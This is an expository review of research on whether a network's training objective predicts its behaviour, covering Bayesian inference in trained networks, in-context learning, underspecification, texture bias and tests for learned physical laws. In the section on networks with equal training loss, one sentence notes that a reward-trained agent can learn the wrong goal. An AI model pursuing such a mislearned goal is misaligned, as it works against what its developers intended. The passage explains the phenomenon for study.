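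A network may produce the optimal outputs without using the optimal calculation. Suppose two programs predict the sixth toss of a coin. One counts the heads in the first five tosses, and the other looks up the sequence in a table of all 32 possibilities. Their outputs can be identical, but only the program that counts can also predict the seventh toss from the first six. The difference between the algorithms therefore matters most for inputs unlike those in training.

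### Learning from correct answers alone

Neuroscientists had designed networks by hand to perform Bayesian calculations, such as weighting two senses by their reliability. *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (Orhan and Ma, 2016) tested whether ordinary networks would learn such calculations. The networks had 200 hidden units (the neurons between input and output) and learned nine tasks from perception research, including combining two cues and finding a target among distractors. The input came from simulated sensory neurons that fired at random around an average rate. This rate varied from trial to trial, and a higher rate made the signal more reliable. After each trial, the learning algorithm received only the true value or the correct category, not a probability.

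Such feedback can be enough because squared error is lowest at the mean of the posterior, just as cross-entropy is lowest at the true probabilities. Suppose that among all trials with a certain input, the true value is 10 half the time and 14 half the time. Always answering 10 gives an average squared error of 8, while always answering 12 gives 4, the lowest possible. A large enough network can approximate the posterior mean, but a small network won't necessarily get close after modest training. Orhan and Ma attributed their small networks' success to the simplicity of the tasks, in which the best answer varies smoothly and depends on only a few combinations of the inputs.

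The trained networks came close to the Bayesian solution in all nine tasks. In tasks where reliability mattered, they did much better than models that ignored differences in reliability.

Orhan and Ma also tested conditions missing from training. They trained one network on just 50 examples in which the two cues were equally reliable, either both weak or both strong, and then tested it with one cue up to five times as strong as the other. The network gave more weight to the stronger cue, and its typical error was only 10.9% above the optimum.

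The form of the best estimate helps explain this. Each sensory neuron responds most to one value, and when signals are strong, the best estimate is roughly the average preferred value across all spikes (nerve impulses) from both cues. If one cue produces 50 spikes with an average preferred value of 10 and the other produces 10 spikes with an average of 16, the estimate is (500 + 160)/60 = 11. A network that learns to pool spikes will weight unequal cues correctly without training on them. But a network that estimates each cue separately and takes the midpoint, which is 13 here, would have almost as low a training loss. The successful forecast therefore also depended on inductive bias, as Orhan and Ma acknowledged.

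Orhan and Ma found that their networks kept more information than the objective required. To minimize squared error, a network has to output the mean of the posterior but not its width. They froze the hidden layer of a network trained on two cues and connected it to a larger network that received a third cue. The larger network combined all three almost optimally, which it could not have done without information about the reliability of the first two.

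In a categorization task, a network received the same sequence of trials as a monkey, with its learning rate adjusted to fit the monkey's learning curve. The network went through the same two suboptimal strategies as the monkey, in the same order, which fitting the learning rate did not guarantee. Human participants learned faster than the networks, perhaps because the experimenters had described the categories to them beforehand.

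### Patterns that a network detects poorly

A network trained on one objective can come close to the optimum for some inputs and fall far short of it for others. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, had ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, report whether a known faint pattern was present in an image from a simulated camera. The only noise was random variation in the number of photons each pixel caught. They trained the network separately for each pattern and contrast level, on 300,000 images each time, and calculated the ideal observer's performance on the same task.

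They measured contrast sensitivity, the reciprocal of the contrast needed to reach a d′ of 1.5. Dividing the network's sensitivity by the ideal observer's and squaring the result gives the network's efficiency, because a pattern's energy is proportional to the square of its contrast.

| Pattern | Network's sensitivity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Regular stripes | 3% below ideal | 94% |
| Faces | 6% below ideal | 89% |
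| Repetitive textures | 18% below ideal | 67% |
| Irregular textures | About a third of ideal | About 11% |
| Stripes with the pixels scrambled | 70% below ideal | 9% |

Reith and Wandell's summaries of the shortfall for irregular patterns vary from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 5. The network also matched the ideal observer when a simple pattern could appear in any of 16 places.

Scrambling makes no difference to the ideal observer. Let Nᵢ be the number of photons at pixel i, and let αᵢ and βᵢ be the average numbers without and with the pattern. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

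Σ Nᵢ ln(βᵢ/αᵢ) − Σ (βᵢ − αᵢ).

The rule is a weighted sum in which each pixel contributes separately, so a pixel's position is irrelevant. A linear classifier that learns one weight per pixel was unaffected by the scrambling. It did better than ResNet-18 on the scrambled stripes but much worse on intact ones.

Reith and Wandell attributed the problem to the network's architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which suits patterns that repeat. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, but its first layer has only about 2% as many weights as the ideal observer needs to distinguish the pattern from noise. Two other convolutional networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, had half the ideal sensitivity to faces. Someone who knew the objective and the data, but not the architecture, could not have predicted these differences. The experiment does not show whether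 ResNet-18 is unable to represent the ideal rule for scrambled patterns or whether training fails to find it.

### Why training on many tasks produces Bayesian updating

In memory-based meta-learning, researchers train a network on many short episodes, each with a new task drawn from the same distribution. The network's weights do not change within an episode, so it can adapt to the new task only by storing information in its internal state. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explained in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* why this training favors Bayesian updating.

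Suppose that every episode uses a new coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the network must predict each toss. Consider all the episodes that begin with heads, heads, tails, heads. The next toss is heads in two-thirds of them, because coins that favor heads are more likely to produce such a start. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequency, so the best prediction is 2/3. A statistician who started with a uniform prior over coins and applied Bayes' rule would get the same answer. After h heads in n tosses, both give

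P(heads) = (h + 1)/(n + 2).

A network that predicted using the raw proportion of heads would be certain of heads after one toss that landed heads. That prediction would be wrong a third of the time, and each error would incur infinite loss.

The argument is general. If θ is the task and observations are independent once the task is fixed, the prediction with the lowest average loss is

p(next | past) = ∫ p(next | θ) p(θ | past) dθ,

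which averages the predictions for each task according to its posterior probability. The prior is the frequency of the tasks in training, so a theorist can't adjust it to fit the network's behavior. If every training coin were fair, the best network would ignore the tosses and always predict 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues' conclusion applies only if training reaches the optimum and the network has enough memory. To predict coin flips, the network needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. These counts are a sufficient statistic, a summary of past observations that contains everything relevant to the prediction.

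### Optimal answers and the optimal algorithm

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested both the behavior and the internal states of meta-trained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that update an internal state with each new input. They used ten prediction tasks and four tasks in which the network repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They could calculate the optimal solution to each task.

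For each task, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten copies of the network on episodes of 20 steps. The copies behaved differently early in training but converged on behavior almost indistinguishable from the optimum. This is good evidence that the objective and the data determined the result, although the copies shared an architecture and a learning algorithm. For the slot machines, several strategies can be equally good, so they compared total rewards rather than individual choices.

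To compare algorithms, they trained another network to translate the LSTM's internal states into the states of the Bayesian calculation, and then did the reverse. The first translation worked well, but the reverse was harder, apparently because the LSTM kept unnecessary information. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the Bayesian calculation in the same state, with two heads and one tail, but may leave the LSTM in different states, because training did not reward discarding the order.

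Trained and untrained networks often did not differ significantly in how accurately their states could be matched to the Bayesian ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspected that a random recurrent network retains some information about nearly everything in its input, and that a flexible translator can reconstruct the counts from it. Without a comparison to an untrained network, finding an optimal quantity in a network's activations (the numbers its neurons produce) is therefore weak evidence about its algorithm.

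The results also depend on the training procedure. Ordinary meta-training favors agents that respond only to expected reward, but *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes modified procedures that produce agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Language models learn to adapt as a by-product of predicting text, whereas meta-learning researchers train networks explicitly to adapt. Given a few sentences that pair famous people with their nationalities, GPT-3 will complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that this ability, called in-context learning, results from the structure of ordinary documents. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context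 learning.

In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, that affects the whole text. Predicting the next word well requires inferring the concept from the words so far. Examples in a prompt also provide evidence about a concept, so a model that predicts documents optimally will infer the concept and continue the prompt accordingly.

Inferring the right concept from a prompt is difficult because prompts are unlike documents. A biography usually moves from a person's nationality to their occupation, while a prompt jumps to another person's name. Suppose each example multiplies the odds of the right concept over a rival by four, and the jump at most halves them. The odds then at least double with each example and rise at least 1,024-fold after ten. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, in-context predictions become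 optimal as examples accumulate if the evidence in each example outweighs the possible damage from the jump. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per jump.

The proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a process that produces tokens as it moves randomly between hidden states. They trained LSTMs and transformers on these documents. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens.

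Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicted. In-context learning failed when the training documents had only one concept or random transitions between tokens. It also failed on prompts from concepts that were absent from training, which an ideal Bayesian would have given a prior probability of zero. But the 2023 survey describes later work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor and generalized to new classes of functions. The diversity of the training tasks affects whether transformers generalize in this way.

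The theory did not predict how well each network would do. The table compares three networks trained on documents with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and tested with 64 examples.

| Network | Loss on new documents | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 85% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 96% |

The two transformers' accuracies had overlapping margins of error, but the LSTM was clearly more accurate even though its loss was slightly higher. Xie and colleagues suggested that the LSTM's architecture resembles a hidden Markov model. Prompts are off-distribution, so a network's loss on documents does not determine how it responds to prompts.

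They also found that reordering the same four examples changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10% to 40%. This sensitivity to order would be a mistake for a predictor given the information that order was irrelevant, but it is less clearly one for a predictor of documents, where order matters.

### Belief states in network activations

A theory of optimal prediction can also specify what information a network should contain. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on transformers trained on hidden Markov models. For such data, an ideal predictor keeps track of a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Let b(i) be the current probability of state i, and let Tₓ(i, j) be the probability of producing token x and moving from state i to state j. After token x, the new belief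 is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) Tₓ(i, j) / P(x).

One example sequence repeats the pattern 0, 1, random binary digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 can infer that the random digit comes next, followed by a 0. A reader who sees 10 is equally likely to be at the start of the pattern or one step into it. After both 01 and 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The digit following it is certain to be 0 in the case of 01, but is 1 with probability 3/4 in the case of 10. The two belief states therefore differ even though they give the same prediction for the next token.

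Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's possible beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. They used linear regression to predict these beliefs from 64 activations in the network's final layer, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so random activations could not explain it. The regression still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predictions showed no structure.

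A second process produced two random bits and then a third that depended on whether the first two differed. It had 36 belief states, many with the same best prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Training on the next token had led the network to also keep information about later tokens. This information was spread across several layers, and the last layer did not contain all of it.

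The prediction was demanding because Shai and colleagues derived the shape from the data-generating process alone. However, it concerns what information the network has and does not show how the network computes or uses that information. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks, and interprets attention as building this geometry by moving information between beliefs. Recurrent networks lack the transformer's attention mechanism, so on this interpretation the two kinds of network reach the same representation by different computations.

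Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, applied the same reasoning to embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a network represents its input. They identified three cases where theory determines the best content. If observations are independent draws from one distribution, the embedding should contain sufficient statistics, such as the counts of heads and tails in a series of coin flips. If a hidden state generates the sequence, the embedding should contain the posterior distribution over states. If there is a fixed set of hypotheses, it should contain the posterior distribution over those hypotheses. They found all three kinds of information in transformers. Anderson had asked the same kind of question about memory, but Zhang and colleagues could examine the representation directly.

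More recent work has measured more precisely how closely networks match the optimal solution, and shown how much this depends on architecture. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built tasks they call Bayesian wind tunnels, in which the exact posterior is known and memorizing the training data cannot produce the right answers. Small transformers reproduced the posterior with errors of 0.001 to 0.0001 bits. Plain feed-forward networks of the same capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger.

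Orhan and Ma's feed-forward networks solved simpler problems, so their success does not contradict this. Agarwal and colleagues divided Bayesian inference into three operations: accumulating evidence, updating beliefs about something that changes over time, and retrieving a stored hypothesis by its content. Tasks require different combinations of these operations, and not every architecture can perform all three. A forecaster who knows the objective therefore also needs to know which operations the task requires and whether the network can perform them. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) continues this line of work.

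### The martingale test

Researchers can't calculate the exact posterior for a language model trained on web text, but they can check whether its predictions are consistent with each other. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must have when the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The property requires that imagining additional data does not change a prediction on average.

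For example, after three heads in four tosses, the Bayesian with a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 2/3. If she imagines that the next toss is heads, her prediction for the toss after it rises to 5/7, and if she imagines tails, it falls to 4/7. Weighted by how likely each result is, these average

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3,

the same as before. If the average were 0.7, she would have become more confident of heads without learning anything.

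Falck and colleagues ran the equivalent test on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in three experiments with simple artificial data. They gave a model some observations, had it generate more, and checked whether its predictions drifted. The predictions did not drift when the model generated a short sequence, but in some settings they did when the sequence was longer. The models' uncertainty also did not decrease with more data as it would in Bayesian learning. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

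The drift matters in practice. In the paper's example, a company reviews a drug trial at the halfway point and has a language model fill in the remaining patients' results to help decide whether to stop early. If the model violates the martingale property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it fills in that patient first or last, even though the order should make no difference.

The test is good evidence that these models do not treat such data as a Bayesian statistician would, but weaker evidence that they fail to approximate the best predictor of their training text. Sequences on the web often have trends or are in alphabetical or numerical order, so the best predictor of web text might also expect drift in a list of numbers. Determining whether the models depart from that predictor would require knowing how such sequences usually continue in the training data.

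Falck and colleagues' result is compatible with the close match that Agarwal and colleagues later found. Agarwal and colleagues trained transformers on the same kind of data that they used to calculate the posterior, while Falck and colleagues compared language models with a posterior for data that may be unlike most of the models' training data. The language models that Falck and colleagues tested are also several generations old. Whether a language model behaves like a Bayesian may vary from task to task, and *AutoElicit* (2024) tests this for each task. It approximates the internal model behind a language model's predictions and checks whether the language model combines its prior with the examples as Bayes' rule requires.

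## Networks with equal training loss and different behavior, 2018 to 2026

A network can reach the lowest possible training loss and still behave in ways that a forecaster who knows only its objective would not predict, just as a cash register can add correctly until a bill passes 999.99. The network's behavior on inputs outside the training distribution depends on its inductive bias.

### Red squares and blue circles

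Suppose every training image shows either a red square, labeled A, or a blue circle, labeled B. Color and shape predict the label equally well. Let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. A very small network with weight a on color and weight b on shape gives label A the probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × c + b × s))).

In the training images, c always equals s, so only the sum a + b affects the loss. The table shows three networks in which the sum is 4.

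| Weight on color | Weight on shape | Training loss (nats) | P(A) for a red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 2% |

A million more red squares and blue circles would not help to choose between them.

The network's output for a red circle depends on how it learns. Gradient descent, the standard learning algorithm, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. Since c and s are equal in every training image, the weights a and b change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If a starts at 0.3 and b at −0.1, the trained network gives the red circle a 60% probability of being A. If the starting values are swapped, the probability is 40%.

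Now suppose that color affects the input more strongly than shape, so that c is 3 or −3. The weight on color then grows three times as fast as the weight on shape. If both weights start at zero and training stops at the same loss as before, the network gives the red circle a 96% probability of being A. Someone who knew that color had the stronger effect could predict this answer, but not from the objective alone. Similarly, if two goals always coincide in training, an agent trained by reward can learn the wrong one.

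### Texture and shape

Photographs are ambiguous in the same way, because an object's outline and its surface usually indicate the same label. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by making 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, ResNet-50 22%, and the other three networks between 17% and 43%.

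Texture is enough to do fairly well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that can use only 9-by-9-pixel patches, which are too small to contain most outlines. The right label was among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They also repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained and tested the small-patch network on these images, its accuracy fell to 10%. ResNet-50 reached 79%, and it now classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. This new preference came from the data, since the architecture had not changed.

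Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that routine details of training also affect whether a network favors shape or texture. Developers often train networks on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the photograph and may cut off much of an object's outline. Cropping around the center instead raised ResNet-50's preference for shape from 19.5% to 28.4%. In separate experiments, larger random crops, color distortion, blur, noise and longer training together raised it to 62.2%. Architecture and training objective had smaller effects. A forecaster therefore has to consider the altered images the network receives, not just the original photographs.

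The networks could learn shape when the labels required it. Hermann and colleagues trained some of them on large letters made of copies of a small letter, and these networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

The increase in shape preference to 62.2% reduced ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%. Some of the preference for texture may therefore be close to loss-optimal, since telling apart dog breeds with similar outlines requires attention to their fur. Someone who had studied the data could have predicted that part of the preference. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on ordinary and repainted photographs and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the ordinary ones, it reached 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the 76.1% from ordinary training.

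In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the original finding, arguing that forcing a network to choose between conflicting cues confounds the result. With weights of 2.1 on color and 1.9 on shape, for example, the small network above would classify every red circle by color, although it relies on the two almost equally. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed shape, texture and color in turn. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer architectures and training methods reduce this reliance considerably.

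Burgert and colleagues also found that the cues networks rely on vary by field. Networks for ordinary photographs relied mainly on shape, those for medical images relied mainly on color, and those for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. If they are right, the 2018 experiment identified the wrong cue, but the cue a network relies on still depends on its training data.

### One hundred copies of BERT

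The texture experiments concern a preference that many networks share, but copies of the same network can also differ from each other. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

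On new examples from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. In the training data, a sentence that reuses the words of another often follows from it. A network that relies on this overlap will wrongly label "The lawyer visited the doctor" as following from "The doctor visited the lawyer." Accuracy on pairs of this kind ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

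The 100 copies behaved similarly on some tests, including one with passive sentences. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", but on pairs of this type even the best copy was right only 4% of the time. Anyone who had tested one copy could have predicted that the other 99 would fail on these pairs, although one copy would have been a poor guide to how the rest handled swapped subjects and objects.

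McCoy and colleagues attributed the variation to the many solutions that the network is equally likely to learn, so that small chance differences in training determine which one it reaches. Later work supports this explanation. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that handled word order relatively well and those that relied on overlap lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

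### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the problem is widespread. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. This is a problem when the networks behave differently on other data.

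They distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which a cue that helps in training will be missing or unreliable later. One network for diagnosing skin lesions, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. In a structural conflict, all well-trained copies should make the same mistake, and a forecaster can predict it from the data. With underspecification, the mistakes vary between copies that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes random choices in training, such as the initial weights.

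Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two adjustable numbers. At first, each infected person infects β others per day, and people remain infectious for D days on average. Infections grow early on at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference. It is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, so the fit gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

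D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the neural network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each with a different random seed. The copies' accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on altered ones.

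They found similar variation in practical applications:

- **Eye disease.** Ten copies of a network that examines photographs of the retina varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training than on the standard test.
- **Kidney injury.** Networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records relied to different degrees on when and how doctors had ordered blood tests. In a preliminary experiment, a network that never received the time did just as well on the standard test, so the objective had not required it to use this cue.
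- **Gender and occupation.** Copies of BERT judged how similar sentences about men, women and various professions were. The correlation between their gender associations and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and had little relation to their accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues also repeated BERT's pretraining from five seeds, whereas McCoy and colleagues had kept the pretraining fixed. The pretraining seed affected the models' use of shortcuts too, so some of the variation arose before fine-tuning.

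### Where the bias comes from

Networks favor some solutions over others that fit equally well, and one of the two main explanations is that simple functions occupy more of parameter space, the set of all possible settings of a network's weights and biases. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) makes this argument.

For example, suppose a single neuron has two inputs, each either 1 or −1, and answers yes when the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias is positive. Drawing the two weights and the bias at random from a standard normal distribution produces one of 14 rules. Six are very simple: always yes, always no, and four that depend on only one input. Each of these six has a probability of 10.8%. The other eight, such as "yes if either input is 1", depend on both inputs and have a probability of 4.4% each.

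Suppose that the training examples require a yes for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a no for (−1, −1). Two rules fit: "yes if the first input is 1" and "yes if either input is 1". They disagree about (−1, 1), which did not occur in training. If training selects among the rules that fit in proportion to their original probabilities, the neuron will follow the simpler rule

10.8 / (10.8 + 4.4) = 71%

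of the time. The share of parameter space thus acts as a prior, and the training data eliminate the functions that do not fit. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) explains why such a prior would help networks generalize: real data tend to have simple descriptions, so the simple functions that a network favors are often close to the truth.

The argument depends on several conditions, such as having many parameter settings for each function. A less well understood condition is, roughly, that the relation between parameters and functions does not resemble a pseudorandom number generator. The 2018 paper describes the question of when this condition holds as a deep problem that needs further research.

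The second explanation is that gradient descent learns some patterns earlier than others. In the red circle example, the color signal was stronger, so the weight on color grew faster. Once color had reduced the loss, little error remained to strengthen the weight on shape. A network that relied only on shape could have had the same loss, so the preference for color came from the learning process.

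If the first explanation is enough, any method of finding parameters with low loss should yield much the same preferences, but if the second is right, the preferences should change with the learning algorithm or its settings. The literature is divided. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) cites both a paper on how gradient descent learns functions of increasing complexity and one arguing that generalization does not depend on any bias of gradient descent. Hermann and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay (which keeps weights small) changed the preference for shape. But ImageNet accuracy also changed, so this was not a clean comparison of equally good solutions.

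Under either explanation, a forecaster cannot just predict "the simplest solution". In the neuron example, 29% of trained neurons would follow the more complex rule, and the BERT results would be expected if two or more solutions are about equally accessible. Simplicity also depends on the measure. Fur might be simpler than an outline for a network with small filters, but more complex for a person describing the image in words. A theorist who chooses the measure after seeing the network's behavior can always call the result simple, much as a theorist of the mind can choose among rival rational theories of one task.

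### Testing for Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a trained network's inductive bias to test whether it had learned the laws behind its training data. They gave the network a small amount of data about a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A network that has learned those laws should extrapolate in ways they allow.

Vafa et al. (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets, using 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

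Vafa and colleagues ran an automated search for the formula that best described the network's answers. The search produced a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas did not include the distance. As a check, they ran the same search on a simple predictor with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law every time.

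One objection is that a planet's positions do not reveal its mass, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. Representing the mass would therefore not have helped the network with its original objective. To allow for this, the fine-tuning data included the force at two moments of each test orbit. Since the masses stay constant, the network only had to apply the inverse-square rule to the other moments. For example, if the force is 8 at distance 1, it should be 2 at distance 2. In a further experiment on pairs of bodies with similar masses, the search again found a wrong formula, in which force fell exponentially with distance.

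These results make sense if the network learned regularities in the shapes of orbits. Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with forces. A network that predicts positions as Kepler did and one that calculates forces could have the same training loss.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. At least 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. To test whether the networks tracked the board, Vafa and colleagues assigned a random yes or no to each board position, fine-tuned the networks on small samples of these labels, and checked how they labeled other sequences of moves. The networks often gave different labels to sequences that led to the same board. They were also more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. The transformer scored 0.46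 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

The objective helps explain this error, because boards with the same legal moves require much the same prediction of the next move. However, Shai and colleagues found transformers that kept distinctions irrelevant to the next token. These findings are compatible, since a network may contain information that it does not use when learning a new task. The Othello networks' knowledge was still useful for another task. After fine-tuning, the pretrained transformer could tell which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer that had not been trained on the game.

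In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the force at 10 of 450 points in each of five solar systems, without saying what the numbers represented. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor, but developers have since replaced all three. The method is also limited in general because researchers must propose the laws to test for. It can provide evidence that a network did not learn Newton's law without identifying what the network learned instead.

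### Whether more data solve the problem

Larger and more varied training sets can leave less of a network's behavior undetermined. McCoy and colleagues suggested training sets that cover more linguistic phenomena, as an alternative to networks with stronger inductive biases. In the red circle example, if one training image in a thousand is a red circle labeled B, the network that relies only on color has an extra loss of 4 nats on that image, or 0.004 nats averaged over the training set, so the objective now favors shape. But if red circles are much rarer, they barely affect the average loss, like rare contexts in a language model's text, and training may end before the network corrects the error.

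D'Amour and colleagues studied networks at two scales, using 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on the JFT-300M image collection. They tested both on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Average accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
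| How often two copies disagree on ImageNet | 16% | 6% |
| How often two copies disagree on ObjectNet | 51% | 25% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy on pixelated images | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Standard deviation of accuracy on low-contrast images | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |

The copies of BiT were more accurate and disagreed less than half as often, but they still disagreed on a quarter of the ObjectNet photographs and varied more on low-contrast images. Because they shared pretrained weights, the comparison probably understates how much independently trained copies would differ.

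Language models show a similar pattern. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of models trained with different seeds. The models grew more alike early in training and then diverged sharply. The larger models later slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent tokens than for rare ones, as expected from a loss that weights each context by how often it occurs. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes research in which repeated pretraining runs developed in broadly similar ways, with some outliers.

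Scale therefore makes predictions from the training objective more reliable for common inputs, and for unusual ones that the added data cover. It does not guarantee that networks with similar losses will respond alike to further training. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 pretraining runs that differed only in their seed. Among runs with final losses within a 5% band, generalization after fine-tuning varied by a factor of 7.2. Only 15 of the 278 runs reached the top two categories for generalization. The 27 runs with the lowest loss included two of these 15, about as many as a random selection of 27 runs would.

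## Predicting language models from next-word prediction, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can calculate the loss-optimal prediction for coin tosses or hidden Markov models, but not for every context in web text. People who predict large language models' behavior from their training objective have therefore drawn weaker conclusions, such as which of two tasks a model will do better or how often it must state something false, and even these seldom follow from the objective alone.

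### How much the objective demands

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that learning from text people wrote need not limit language models to human ability, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer of the list only had to multiply, but a model given 8,633 has to factor it to predict that the next number is 89 or 97.

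Suppose the writer picked two different primes at random from the 21 that have two digits. A model that infers nothing from the product has an expected loss of ln 21 = 3.04 nats on the first factor. A model that can factor the product has a loss of ln 2 = 0.69 nats, because either factor is equally likely to come first. The objective therefore rewards factoring, which the writer didn't need to do.

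Yudkowsky made the same point about mistakes. Training rewards a model for predicting which mistake a writer will make, but an actress who can imitate a friend's mistakes need not be as error-prone as the friend. People also spend hours writing passages, while a model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. He concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a network solved it by thinking the way humans do.

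A commenter on the essay agreed that human ability is not a ceiling but rejected much of the reasoning. The commenter argued that we can infer very little about what a system with limited resources will do from what its loss function rewards. For example, some people try to predict lottery numbers because success would pay, but we can't infer much about people from that. The commenter also argued that a limited predictor would not use much of its capacity to predict someone's random slips. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the claim that training on human text cannot produce abilities beyond those of the people who wrote it.

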